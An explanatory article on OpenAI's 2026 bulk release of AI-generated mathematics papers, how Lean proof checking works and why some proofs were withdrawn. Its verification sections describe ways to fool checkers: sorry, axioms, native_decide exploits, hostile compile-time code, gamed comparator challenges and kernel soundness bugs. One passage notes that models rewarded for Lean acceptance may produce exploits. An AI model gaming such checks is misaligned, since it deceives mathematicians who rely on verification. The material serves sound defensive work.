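# Releasing AI-generated mathematics in bulk: how the proofs are checked, why some are withdrawn, and what mathematicians need to absorb them

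## What makes a mathematical result proved, and what is a bulk release?

A bulk release is the publication of many AI-generated mathematical results at once, too many for experts to read in the usual way. The largest was on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Each manuscript is a single paper, and several may address the same problem. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

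Mathematicians' established ways of deciding which results to believe developed around papers that arrive one at a time, each with an author who can explain it.

### Theorems, conjectures and proofs

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved, and a conjecture is one that mathematicians think is probably true but nobody has proved. A proof is an argument that derives the statement from axioms and earlier theorems by steps that allow no exceptions. Checking a billion examples does not prove a statement about all numbers, though a single counterexample disproves it. A disproof needs the same rigour as any other proof, because its author has to show that the counterexample has the claimed properties.

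Nearly all published proofs are informal, meaning that an expert writes them in prose and formulas for other experts. The author skips steps that a specialist can fill in and cites other papers for results the argument needs. A reader from a neighbouring field may be unable to tell a harmless omission from a gap.

In a formal proof, the author writes the statement and every step in a language with fixed rules, so that a machine can check them. OpenAI publishes its formal proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. Formalisation means rewriting an informal proof in such a language, and a result is unformalised if it has a written proof but no complete set of published Lean files. People must still check that the Lean statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI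 Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

A correct proof can be nearly unreadable. By 22 August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had a Lean-checked proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Quanta Magazine quotes the 7 September statement announcing their results, in which Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

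### How a proof wins acceptance

Mathematicians usually make a new paper public first as a preprint, a version that no journal has yet reviewed. They then submit it to a journal for peer review, in which an editor sends it to one or more referees. Referees are specialists, normally anonymous, who read the argument, ask for changes and recommend that the journal accept or reject the paper. For a long proof, this can take a year or more. Referees judge whether the argument works and whether the result is new and interesting. Unlike a computer proof checker, which verifies every step, they spend most of their effort on the steps that look doubtful.

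Journal acceptance is only part of how a mathematical result becomes established. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that OpenAI consults, set out the wider norms in September 2026. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Authors also give seminars and conference talks on important work, where colleagues question them. Other mathematicians then use the theorem in their own proofs, and in doing so they recheck the argument, adapt parts of it and sometimes find that a step fails. Confidence in a result builds over years, and no single date marks its acceptance.

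Checking for errors is one purpose of this activity, but many mathematicians would not call it the main one. William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that progress in mathematics means advancing human understanding, not only producing proofs. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes much of the profession as returning to that view under pressure from AI. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) describes mathematics as a conversation over millennia and writes fondly of "the slow digestion of the salient points into our mathematical culture". Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true could reject these value judgments, but understanding is useful even to that person, because a reader who knows why a proof works can repair it when a step fails and can see which other problems it might settle.

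### Corrections, withdrawals and retractions

Human mathematicians publish mistakes too, and they handle small and large ones differently. A correction repairs an error and leaves the result standing, either through a new version of the preprint or a notice in the journal. In a withdrawal, whoever issued a preprint announces publicly that it no longer stands, and the record is kept. In a retraction, a journal's editors announce that readers should no longer rely on an article they have published. Withdrawal and retraction both cancel a claim to have proved something, but neither shows that the statement is false, so a conjecture whose proof fails goes back to being open.

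OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its October batch within days because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two manuscripts that depended on the first. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) regard such repairs as normal for mathematics at the frontier. OpenAI had put the manuscripts in its own online repository and not in a journal, so there was nothing to retract and the decision to withdraw was the company's.

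### One AI-generated proof, read in the usual way

In May 2026, a single AI-generated proof went through most of the stages by which mathematicians come to accept a result. It concerned Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart.

A row of $n$ points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ pairs at distance 1, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by choosing the scale of the grid. On a grid of whole numbers, the points (1, 8), (8, 1), (4, 7) and (7, 4) all lie at distance $\sqrt{65}$ from the origin, because 65 is a sum of two squares in more than one way. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ makes all of these distances 1. Numbers with more such representations give more pairs, and the best choice yields $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The term $C/\log\log n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. Erdős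 conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a term that tends to zero. The best proved upper bound, a constant times $n^{4/3}$, dates from 1984 and is much weaker.

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many $n$, the proof constructs arrangements of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians from outside the company, gives a shorter version of the argument.

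The points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers, numbers $a+bi$ in which $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. The new proof replaces them with the integers of larger number fields, which are systems that extend the ordinary fractions by roots of polynomials. For the fields used in the proof, these integers form a regular lattice in a space with $f$ complex coordinates, where $f$ can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that a suitably scaled lattice contains many elements whose absolute value is 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of these elements to a lattice point gives another lattice point, one unit away in each coordinate. The proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives distinct points in an ordinary plane. Any two points joined by one of these steps are still exactly 1 apart. Both the number of points, $n$,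 and the number of unit steps from each point grow exponentially with $f$. If the number of steps grows fast enough to outweigh the losses at the edge of the region, the number of pairs at distance 1 exceeds $n$ by a factor of $n^\delta$, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number.

The construction still needs enough elements of absolute value 1. If an ordinary prime number splits in the larger field into $f$ pairs of conjugate factors, there are $(k+1)^f$ ways to choose a power between 0 and $k$ for each pair. The resulting products fall into $h$ classes, where $h$ is the class number of the field, a measure of how badly unique factorisation fails there. At least one class therefore contains at least $(k+1)^f/h$ products, and products in the same class yield the required elements. This helps only if $h$ does not grow too quickly, and older work by Golod and Shafarevich supplies an infinite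 sequence of fields in which it does not.

Specialists recognised most of these tools. According to Alon and colleagues, the new step was to let the degree of the field go to infinity. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists in the companion paper what a person would have needed to make the discovery: serious time for the problem, a willingness to try to refute a conjecture that Erdős believed, confidence that going through other number fields would work, and enough knowledge of class field theory to finish.

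Two OpenAI employees asked Daniel Litt to examine the proof because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction, and that knowledge helped him quickly satisfy himself that it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, relied on colleagues for the algebraic number theory, writing in the same paper that he lacked the background to assess it in detail. He added that, if asked for a quick opinion on a human-written version for the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation".

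The readers also improved the proof. The model had used many primes at once, and Will Sawin noticed that one was enough. The companion paper uses the prime 101 and obtains an exponent of about $1+6.24\times10^{-38}$, which is barely above 1 but enough to refute the conjecture. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin separately raised the exponent to 1.014114. The true exponent is still known only to lie between that figure and $4/3$. Bloom asks whether mathematicians understand discrete geometry better as a result, and answers with "a moderated yes". He says number theory has more to contribute than people suspected, but the proof brings no powerful new geometric tool.

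Later papers began building on the result within months. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five, including one in which Bloom, Sawin and two co-authors disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean formalisation of the main theorem. It assumes two earlier results from the literature, and the researchers checked the statements of both by hand against the published sources. A separate formalisation by a system called Aleph Prover assumes the same two results and runs to roughly 33,000 lines.

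### What a bulk release takes away

An ordinary paper comes with at least one person who has spent months on its argument and can answer questions about it, but a bulk release may come with no such person. AGMAI has separate recommendations for papers that no human yet understands, not even the people who prompted the AI system. OpenAI staff can take responsibility for such a paper by correcting or withdrawing it, but they cannot explain its proof.

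The number of papers results from how AI systems do mathematics. Litt observes in the companion paper that a human mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results have come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of the problems. A company that works through such a list can accumulate hundreds of results before it publishes any.

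Checking proofs also takes readers' time. By the day OpenAI announced the unit-distance proof, outside mathematicians had read it and written their own version. Nine readers for each of the 372 problems in the October batch would mean 3,348 assignments. Many of the problems would need fewer readers, and a Lean proof spares readers much of the line-by-line checking. But specialists are scarce. Litt says his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, has so few practitioners that arguably every problem in it gets too little attention. Four days after the October release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned in its repository notes, quoted in Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

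Mathematicians had objected to the pace before the October batch appeared. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) criticises seeking publicity for results "on market timelines", before the community has had a chance to evaluate them. The complaint applies equally to a single announcement, but a batch increases the backlog of unread work far faster than one paper does.

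### From single claims to hundreds of manuscripts

OpenAI went from disputed posts on social media to batches of several hundred papers in about a year.

- In October 2025 some of the company's researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by its GPT-5 model on problems of Erdős and met a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.
- On 20 February 2026 the company published, in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that leading mathematicians had drawn from their own research.
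- On 20 May 2026 it announced the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture.
- In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, on subjects from sphere packing to quantum complexity, each with Lean files that let anyone recheck the proof.
- On 8 September 2026 the company released OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a written proof and a Lean formalisation showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time.
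- On 21 September 2026 it announced in OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.
- On 6 October 2026 it posted the 722 manuscripts, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.
- On 26 October 2026 it announced three more results, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory, and described the manuscripts in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* as "a form of raw research data".

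## What did OpenAI publish in October 2026?

On 6 October, OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts in a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and every change leaves a dated record. The manuscripts are PDF files in folders named after a title and a date. OpenAI sorted them into 372 result families, each covering one problem or a few closely linked ones, and numbered these in a catalogue.

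Alongside the papers, OpenAI published Lean files for many of the proofs, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, estimates of the computing it had used, and figures on how many problems it had tried. It also set rules for revising and citing the papers, which matter because a manuscript in the repository can change after someone has cited it. OpenAI did not publish the model but says it is working to do so. Until then, nobody outside the company can rerun the model on the same problems and count how often it succeeds.

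The ten summaries cover fewer than 3% of the families. The repository files them under "reasoning traces". Leech and colleagues object to that name because each summary is a compressed account of the model's attempts, not the full record. They report that the ten results also come with the prompts, although OpenAI's announcement mentions only the summaries.

### Families and manuscripts

The average family contains just under two manuscripts, but the number varies by field. Lance Fortnow's catalogue of 7 October lists 73 papers in the 40 families on theoretical computer science and 50 in the 37 families on combinatorics.

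Family 102, for example, groups several papers on the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes a value from a fixed finite set, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either one determines the value of the other. It is easy to check whether all the constraints can be satisfied at once, because one can choose a value for one variable, work out the rest from the constraints, and try another value if they clash. Khot conjectured that the task becomes intractable once a small share of the constraints may fail.

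The main manuscript in the family proves the conjecture by converting logical formulas into unique games. It starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula of a standard type. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and $1/2$, the conversion has two properties:

- If the formula has a satisfying assignment, some choice of values in the game satisfies at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints.
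- If the formula has none, no choice of values satisfies more than a share $\delta$.

Anyone who could quickly tell these two kinds of game apart could therefore quickly solve 3SAT, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

Other manuscripts in the family concern approximation. One proves that, for any fixed c below 2, no fast algorithm can guarantee a vertex cover (a set of points in a network that touches every link) at most c times the smallest possible size, unless 3SAT also has a fast algorithm. Researchers already knew that this would follow from Khot's conjecture. The manuscript instead derives it directly from older theorems, so an error in the main paper would not invalidate it.

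Family 102 has a Lean badge in Fortnow's catalogue, which means the repository contains a formalisation for the family, though not necessarily for every manuscript in it.

### Results from other fields

The best-known number theory manuscript, which is 199 pages long, proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above $7/8$. The function's zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI also published a Lean proof of the result. According to Leech and colleagues, four other papers in the release cite the result.

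A 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem is less well confirmed. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that none exists. The same question for fractions stayed open. The natural plan was to define the whole numbers within the fractions using a simple kind of formula, which would have extended the negative answer to fractions, but nobody could find such a formula. The manuscript takes another route, which depends on two other manuscripts in the release, both about objects from modern number theory. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described those two as unconfirmed. One of them is dated 7 October, the day after the release.

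Two entries from combinatorics show how much the results differ in kind. The first concerns how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart share a colour. Seven colours are enough, and earlier work had shown that four are too few. The new manuscript rules out five, so the answer is six or seven. The second concerns Karol Borsuk's 1933 question of whether every bounded set in $n$-dimensional space can be cut into $n+1$ pieces of smaller diameter. Mathematicians have known since 1993 that the answer is no in high enough dimensions. The new manuscript gives a counterexample in dimension nine, a bounded set that cannot be cut into ten pieces of smaller diameter.

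The catalogue also covers Snaky, a six-square shape that one player tries to complete in a generalised game of noughts and crosses. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) notes that the release solved none of the Millennium Prize Problems, the seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports advances related to three of the five problems that were still unsolved.

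### How the model produced them

OpenAI used the same internal model that had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. The main paper on unique games is dated 23 September, the zeta-function paper 30 September, and the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem 6 October, so the company was still adding major results up to the day it published.

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, which is one running copy of the model that works through a task by itself. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of ChatGPT that spends longer on each question. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and costs between $100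 and $1,000. By contrast, OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem alone.

OpenAI says the zeta-function result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours.

"A single prompt" also describes only the run that succeeded. Earlier runs on the same problem may have failed, and the three-hour average leaves out failed attempts. At three hours each, the 372 results come to 1,116 hours. If the model spent as long on each of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave it, the total was about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published result. On the same assumption, the price per published result would be between $1,100 and $11,000. That is still low compared with a mathematician's salary for the months a research paper can take, but it is more than ten times the price of a successful run.

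### What the percentages count

Commentators have quoted several percentages about the release that do not all have the same base. The table gives each percentage and the number behind it. Counts marked "about" are the reported percentage multiplied by the base.

| Category | Number | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a published result | 372 | about 4,000 problems posed | 9.3% |
| Full solutions | about 234 | 372 problems | 63% |
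| Special cases | about 100 | 372 problems | 27% |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 372 problems | 21% |
| Main results formalised in Lean | 300 | 719 manuscripts | 42% |

Leech and colleagues give the shares for full solutions, special cases and counterexamples as percentages of the 372 problems. Full solutions and special cases together make up 90%. The other 10% is presumably other kinds of partial progress, since Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the results as either resolving problems or making substantial progress on them.

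Counterexamples overlap with the other categories, because a counterexample that refutes a conjecture can also count as a full solution. The counts of 234, 100 and 78 therefore add up to 412, which is 40 more than the number of problems.

The 42% Lean figure is a share of manuscripts. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, gives the underlying count as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, the number left after the three withdrawals, and 300 divided by 719 is 41.7%. This percentage is the easiest to misread because Leech and colleagues list it among figures about the 372 problems, and 42% of 372 would be about 156 families. It does not determine how many families have a complete Lean certificate, because the 300 formalised manuscripts could belong to 300 different families or to far fewer.

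### Why the denominator matters

The simplest success rate for the release is 9.3%, or 372 successes in about 4,000 attempts. Counting only full solutions lowers it to about 5.9%. Either rate would be remarkable for open research problems. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the number of attempts, because readers couldn't calculate a success rate without it.

However, the two numbers in the fraction may count different things. OpenAI sometimes groups questions that mathematicians would list separately into one family. For example, one family covers both Sidorenko's conjecture and the forcing conjecture, two questions about patterns in large networks. If OpenAI posed such questions separately but counted them together afterwards, the model's success rate was higher than 9.3%. It could be as high as 18% if each of the 722 manuscripts answered a different question from the list.

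The choice of problems affects the rate even more. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The list of problems may have changed, so the fall does not show that the model got worse. Suppose that 500 of the 4,000 problems came from a set on which the model succeeds 45% of the time. They would account for 225 of the results, and the other 3,500 problems would account for 147, a rate of 4.2%. The same model would then have all three rates, depending on which problems were counted. To predict how it will do on a new problem, one has to know which set that problem resembles.

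Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics among the results. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, which gives some reason to doubt that the model does best on obscure questions few people had tried. But AI systems ranked the problems by importance, and OpenAI may have put more effort into famous ones, as it apparently did for the zeta function.

When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company gave a cost of less than $2,000 for each solved problem but did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. Three weeks later, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) reported a rumour in *OpenAI, updated*. An unnamed source had said that the team tried "something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions". Persiflage did not know how close the source was to OpenAI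 and allowed for confirmation bias, but found the figure within the expected range. theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated that it implied a success rate of about 2%.

Nobody has confirmed the rumour, and even if it is right, the model may have solved more than 2% of the problems. A reader of the blog replied with another rumour, that OpenAI had plenty of unreleased results. If some of those came from the same 500 problems, the 2% counts only the ten that led to an announcement. The rise from 2% in August to 9.3% in October also doesn't measure the model's progress, because OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model for the August results, and the list of problems and the standard for publication may have changed as well.

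One remedy is to choose the problems in advance. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath: Open Problems, a list of unsolved questions chosen with help from an editorial board of mathematicians. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that impressive individual results make it hard to tell how common such successes are "among problems of significant interest", and offers the list as a stable "denominator". Because the list exists before a model tries it, every problem left unsolved counts as a failure, and successive models can be tested on the same questions. A company can still concentrate its effort on a public list, so a high score would not necessarily mean similar success on the thousands of problems outside it.

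### Changes after 6 October

Besides withdrawing and repairing manuscripts, OpenAI promised to add more Lean files to the repository as it obtained them. The count of 300 formalised main results comes from the first week. The formalised share should grow, so any percentage quoted from the release needs a date.

Mathematicians have also started to rewrite the papers. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced on 24 October a second repository where students, professors and enthusiasts can improve OpenAI's texts. They describe the texts as sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations.

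In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude superseded part of the zeta-function result by proving the Riemann hypothesis, the subject of Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). The hypothesis places all the zeros in question at real part exactly $1/2$, whereas the October theorem only excluded zeros with real part above $7/8$. This matters for estimating how many primes lie below a number $x$. Ignoring smaller factors, the October theorem limits the error in the standard estimate to $x^{7/8}$, and the Riemann hypothesis limits it to $x^{1/2}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, these bounds are 100 trillion and 100 million. The October manuscript also covers Dirichlet $L$-functions, a larger class of functions that describe how primes divide among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and 3, 7, 11, 15. The Riemann hypothesis for the zeta function does not imply that part of the theorem.

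## What does Lean check?

Lean checks that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, both written in Lean's own language. The check does not involve the written manuscript. How far to trust the result depends on what the Lean files contain, which programs checked them and who ran those programs.

### Statements are types and proofs are terms

Programming languages use types to keep different sorts of data apart. The number 3 belongs to the type of whole numbers, so it can't be passed to a function that takes text. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. A statement such as "6 is even" is a type, and a proof of it is an expression, called a term, of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

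The form of the term depends on the form of the statement. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "there is a number $k$ with a certain property" is a pair consisting of a number and a proof that the number has the property.

Complete terms are usually too long to write by hand, so authors use tactics, commands that build the term piece by piece. A tactic may search through thousands of possibilities and may have bugs, but the kernel checks the finished term regardless of how the tactic found it.

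### A complete example

The following Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  refine ⟨m + n, ?_⟩
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

- `theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)` names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, `a` and `b`.
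- `(ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m)` assumes that `a` is even. The symbol `∃` means "there exists", so the assumption is that `a` is twice some number `m`, and `ha` is a name for the proof of it. The rest of the line makes the same assumption about `b`.
- `∃ k, a + b = 2 * k` is the claim: `a + b` is twice some number `k`. The words `:= by` mark the start of the tactics.
- `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha` splits the pair `ha` into the number `m` and a proof, `hm`, that `a = 2 * m`. The next line does the same for `b`.
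- `refine ⟨m + n, ?_⟩` proposes `m + n` as the number `k`. The mark `?_` leaves one thing to prove, namely `a + b = 2 * (m + n)`.
- `rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]` replaces `a` with `2 * m` and `b` with `2 * n`, then multiplies out the right-hand side using the distributive law from Lean's library. Both sides are now `2 * m + 2 * n`, which completes the proof.

The finished term is a function. Given 6 = 2 × 3 and 10 = 2 × 5, it returns 8 and a proof that 6 + 10 = 2 × 8. If the proof had used `m * n` instead of `m + n`, Lean would have reported an error at the last line.

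The first three lines contain the whole statement. Someone who only wants to know what the theorem claims would need to read only those lines, even if the proof were 10,000 lines long instead of four.

### Files that compile without a proof

An author can write `sorry` in place of any proof and work on other parts first. Lean still compiles the file, but with a warning. Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the marks appear even if the theorem relies on a lemma whose own proof is `sorry`. A main theorem can therefore look finished when its hardest step is missing.

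Another way is to declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom in one line, or declare that 0 = 1, from which every other statement follows.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, reveals both. It lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, including those used by its lemmas, and any `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`. An ordinary proof depends on at most three standard axioms:

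- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has at least one, without giving a rule for finding it. Lean's library uses it to derive the principle that every statement is either true or false.

Most mathematicians accept the principles behind all three. But `#print axioms` does not show anything the author assumes as a hypothesis of the theorem, such as `ha` or `hb` above, because hypotheses are part of the statement.

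Some proofs require checking millions of cases, and Lean's kernel calculates slowly. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. Anyone who relies on the theorem must then also trust Lean's compiler and any fast replacement code that programmers have supplied for standard functions.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how its researchers produced a false proof of the theorem in Lean. Lean had two versions of a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When asked for one character at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. The researchers proved by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty and by `native_decide`, which runs the compiled code, that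 it was not. Anything follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. The blue check marks appeared, but `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom with `native_decide` in its name. Lean's developers finished correcting the function five days after the report.

Mathematicians also use `native_decide` for legitimate work. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) discloses 1,215 axioms from `native_decide` in addition to the standard three. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) uses only the standard three. The conjecture is that no three consecutive whole numbers are all powerful, where a number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice. The researchers split the range into 3,524 pieces and had the kernel do the calculation for each. This takes so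 much computing time that rechecking all the pieces exceeds the free allowance of the service that automatically retests their project.

### Honest mistakes and hostile files

`#print axioms` is a good test of an honest author's work, but it is weaker against a file designed to deceive, because Lean files can contain programs, such as tactics, that run during compilation. A hostile program could add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, change how Lean interprets a statement, or tamper with the computer.

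The Lean Language Reference recommends stricter checks for what it calls malicious proofs, including "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs". An AI system can produce a malicious proof without intending to cheat, because developers who reward a model whenever Lean accepts its output reward exploits as much as valid proofs.

A stricter check is lean4checker, a tool that runs every proof in the compiled files through the kernel again. It catches theorems that bypassed the kernel during compilation. But it assumes that the compiled files have a valid format, and it doesn't help if a hostile program has already taken over the computer.

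### Comparator and its challenge files

The tool comparator gives stronger protection, because the person checking the proof sets the statement to be proved before compiling anything from the submitter. According to *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Henrik Böving built it at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Its first intended users were competitions in which AI systems submit proofs for prizes.

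The checker writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. For the theorem about even numbers, it would contain the first three lines of the code above and then `sorry`. The submitted solution contains the same statement with a real proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes what happens next:

1. Comparator compiles the challenge in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can change, and exports the result as data.
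2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It checks that the theorem has the same statement in both files, including every definition on which the statement depends.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the checker has permitted.
5. It sends the exported solution through the Lean kernel. The checker can also have it run a second, independent kernel.

Comparing definitions prevents a simple fraud. For example, a solution could redefine the challenge's `IsEven` property so that it holds for every number. The theorem would look the same in both files, but comparator would reject the solution because the definitions differ.

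Some challenges ask the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof, and these are easier to game. In the documentation's example, the challenge is to provide a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, which comparator accepts because every statement is equivalent to itself. A person or another program has to notice that the answer is useless.

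Comparator also depends on the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware, and above all on the challenge file. If an AI system writes both the challenge and the solution, a match shows only that the two agree.

### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug is a fault that lets someone prove a false statement. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), some entered the kernel when developers added features for Lean 4, the current generation of the language, including faster arithmetic with large numbers. In the summer of 2026, people using AI systems found several more within weeks. The table lists five that Lean's developers describe in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). It also shows how they affected comparator or two alternative checkers, nanoda and lean4lean.

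| Fixed in 2026 | Fault | Found by | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Some definitions could contain variables that nothing had introduced | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator unaffected |
| 28 July | The kernel left part of some data types unchecked | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Comparator affected; nanoda did not have this bug |
| 21 August | The kernel's answer to a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda rejects the false proofs |
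| 21 August | The kernel allowed data to be taken out of a proof | Selsam, with internal models | nanoda affected; lean4lean probably not |
| 21 August | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | Selsam, with internal models | nanoda unaffected |

The 28 July bug became public through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar published the disproof on 25 July in a file that contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour.

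The bug was in how the kernel handled data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds a simplified copy of such a type, but the copy left out any parameter that the type's components did not use, so the kernel never checked what was supplied for that parameter. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit this because an earlier stage of Lean catches the error, but a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel could.

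Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's maintainers had just fixed. In the official postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers conclude that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each program. They add that users need current versions of both programs.

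One of the August bugs is harder to reconcile with that argument, because nanoda had the same bug as the official kernel. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, one can prove that a whole number exists by giving 0 or by giving 1. If Lean let users extract the number from a proof, 0 would equal 1, because the two proofs are equal. The kernel therefore forbids extracting such data from proofs. But when it could not determine whether a term was a statement, it treated the term as a non-statement instead of rejecting it, so the prohibition did not apply.

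Kernel checking can also fail because of other software. Lean uses GMP, a common arithmetic library. Older versions of GMP could give wrong results in rare cases, and some official Linux releases of Lean included an affected version. Lean now requires a newer one.

None of this is evidence that a published theorem is false. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says that the three bugs Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input and do not matter to people who compile only their own code. They could matter to mathematicians who download AI-generated proofs and compile them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness problems, including the two from July, and two of the five affected comparator when it ran without an outside checker.

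### Independent checkers

A second kernel helps most if its programmers wrote it independently. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, whereas the official kernel is in C++. The checker lean4lean is written in Lean itself, but its author derived it from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* cautions that it therefore probably shares some of the same bugs, and lean4lean did share the bug behind the Collatz file.

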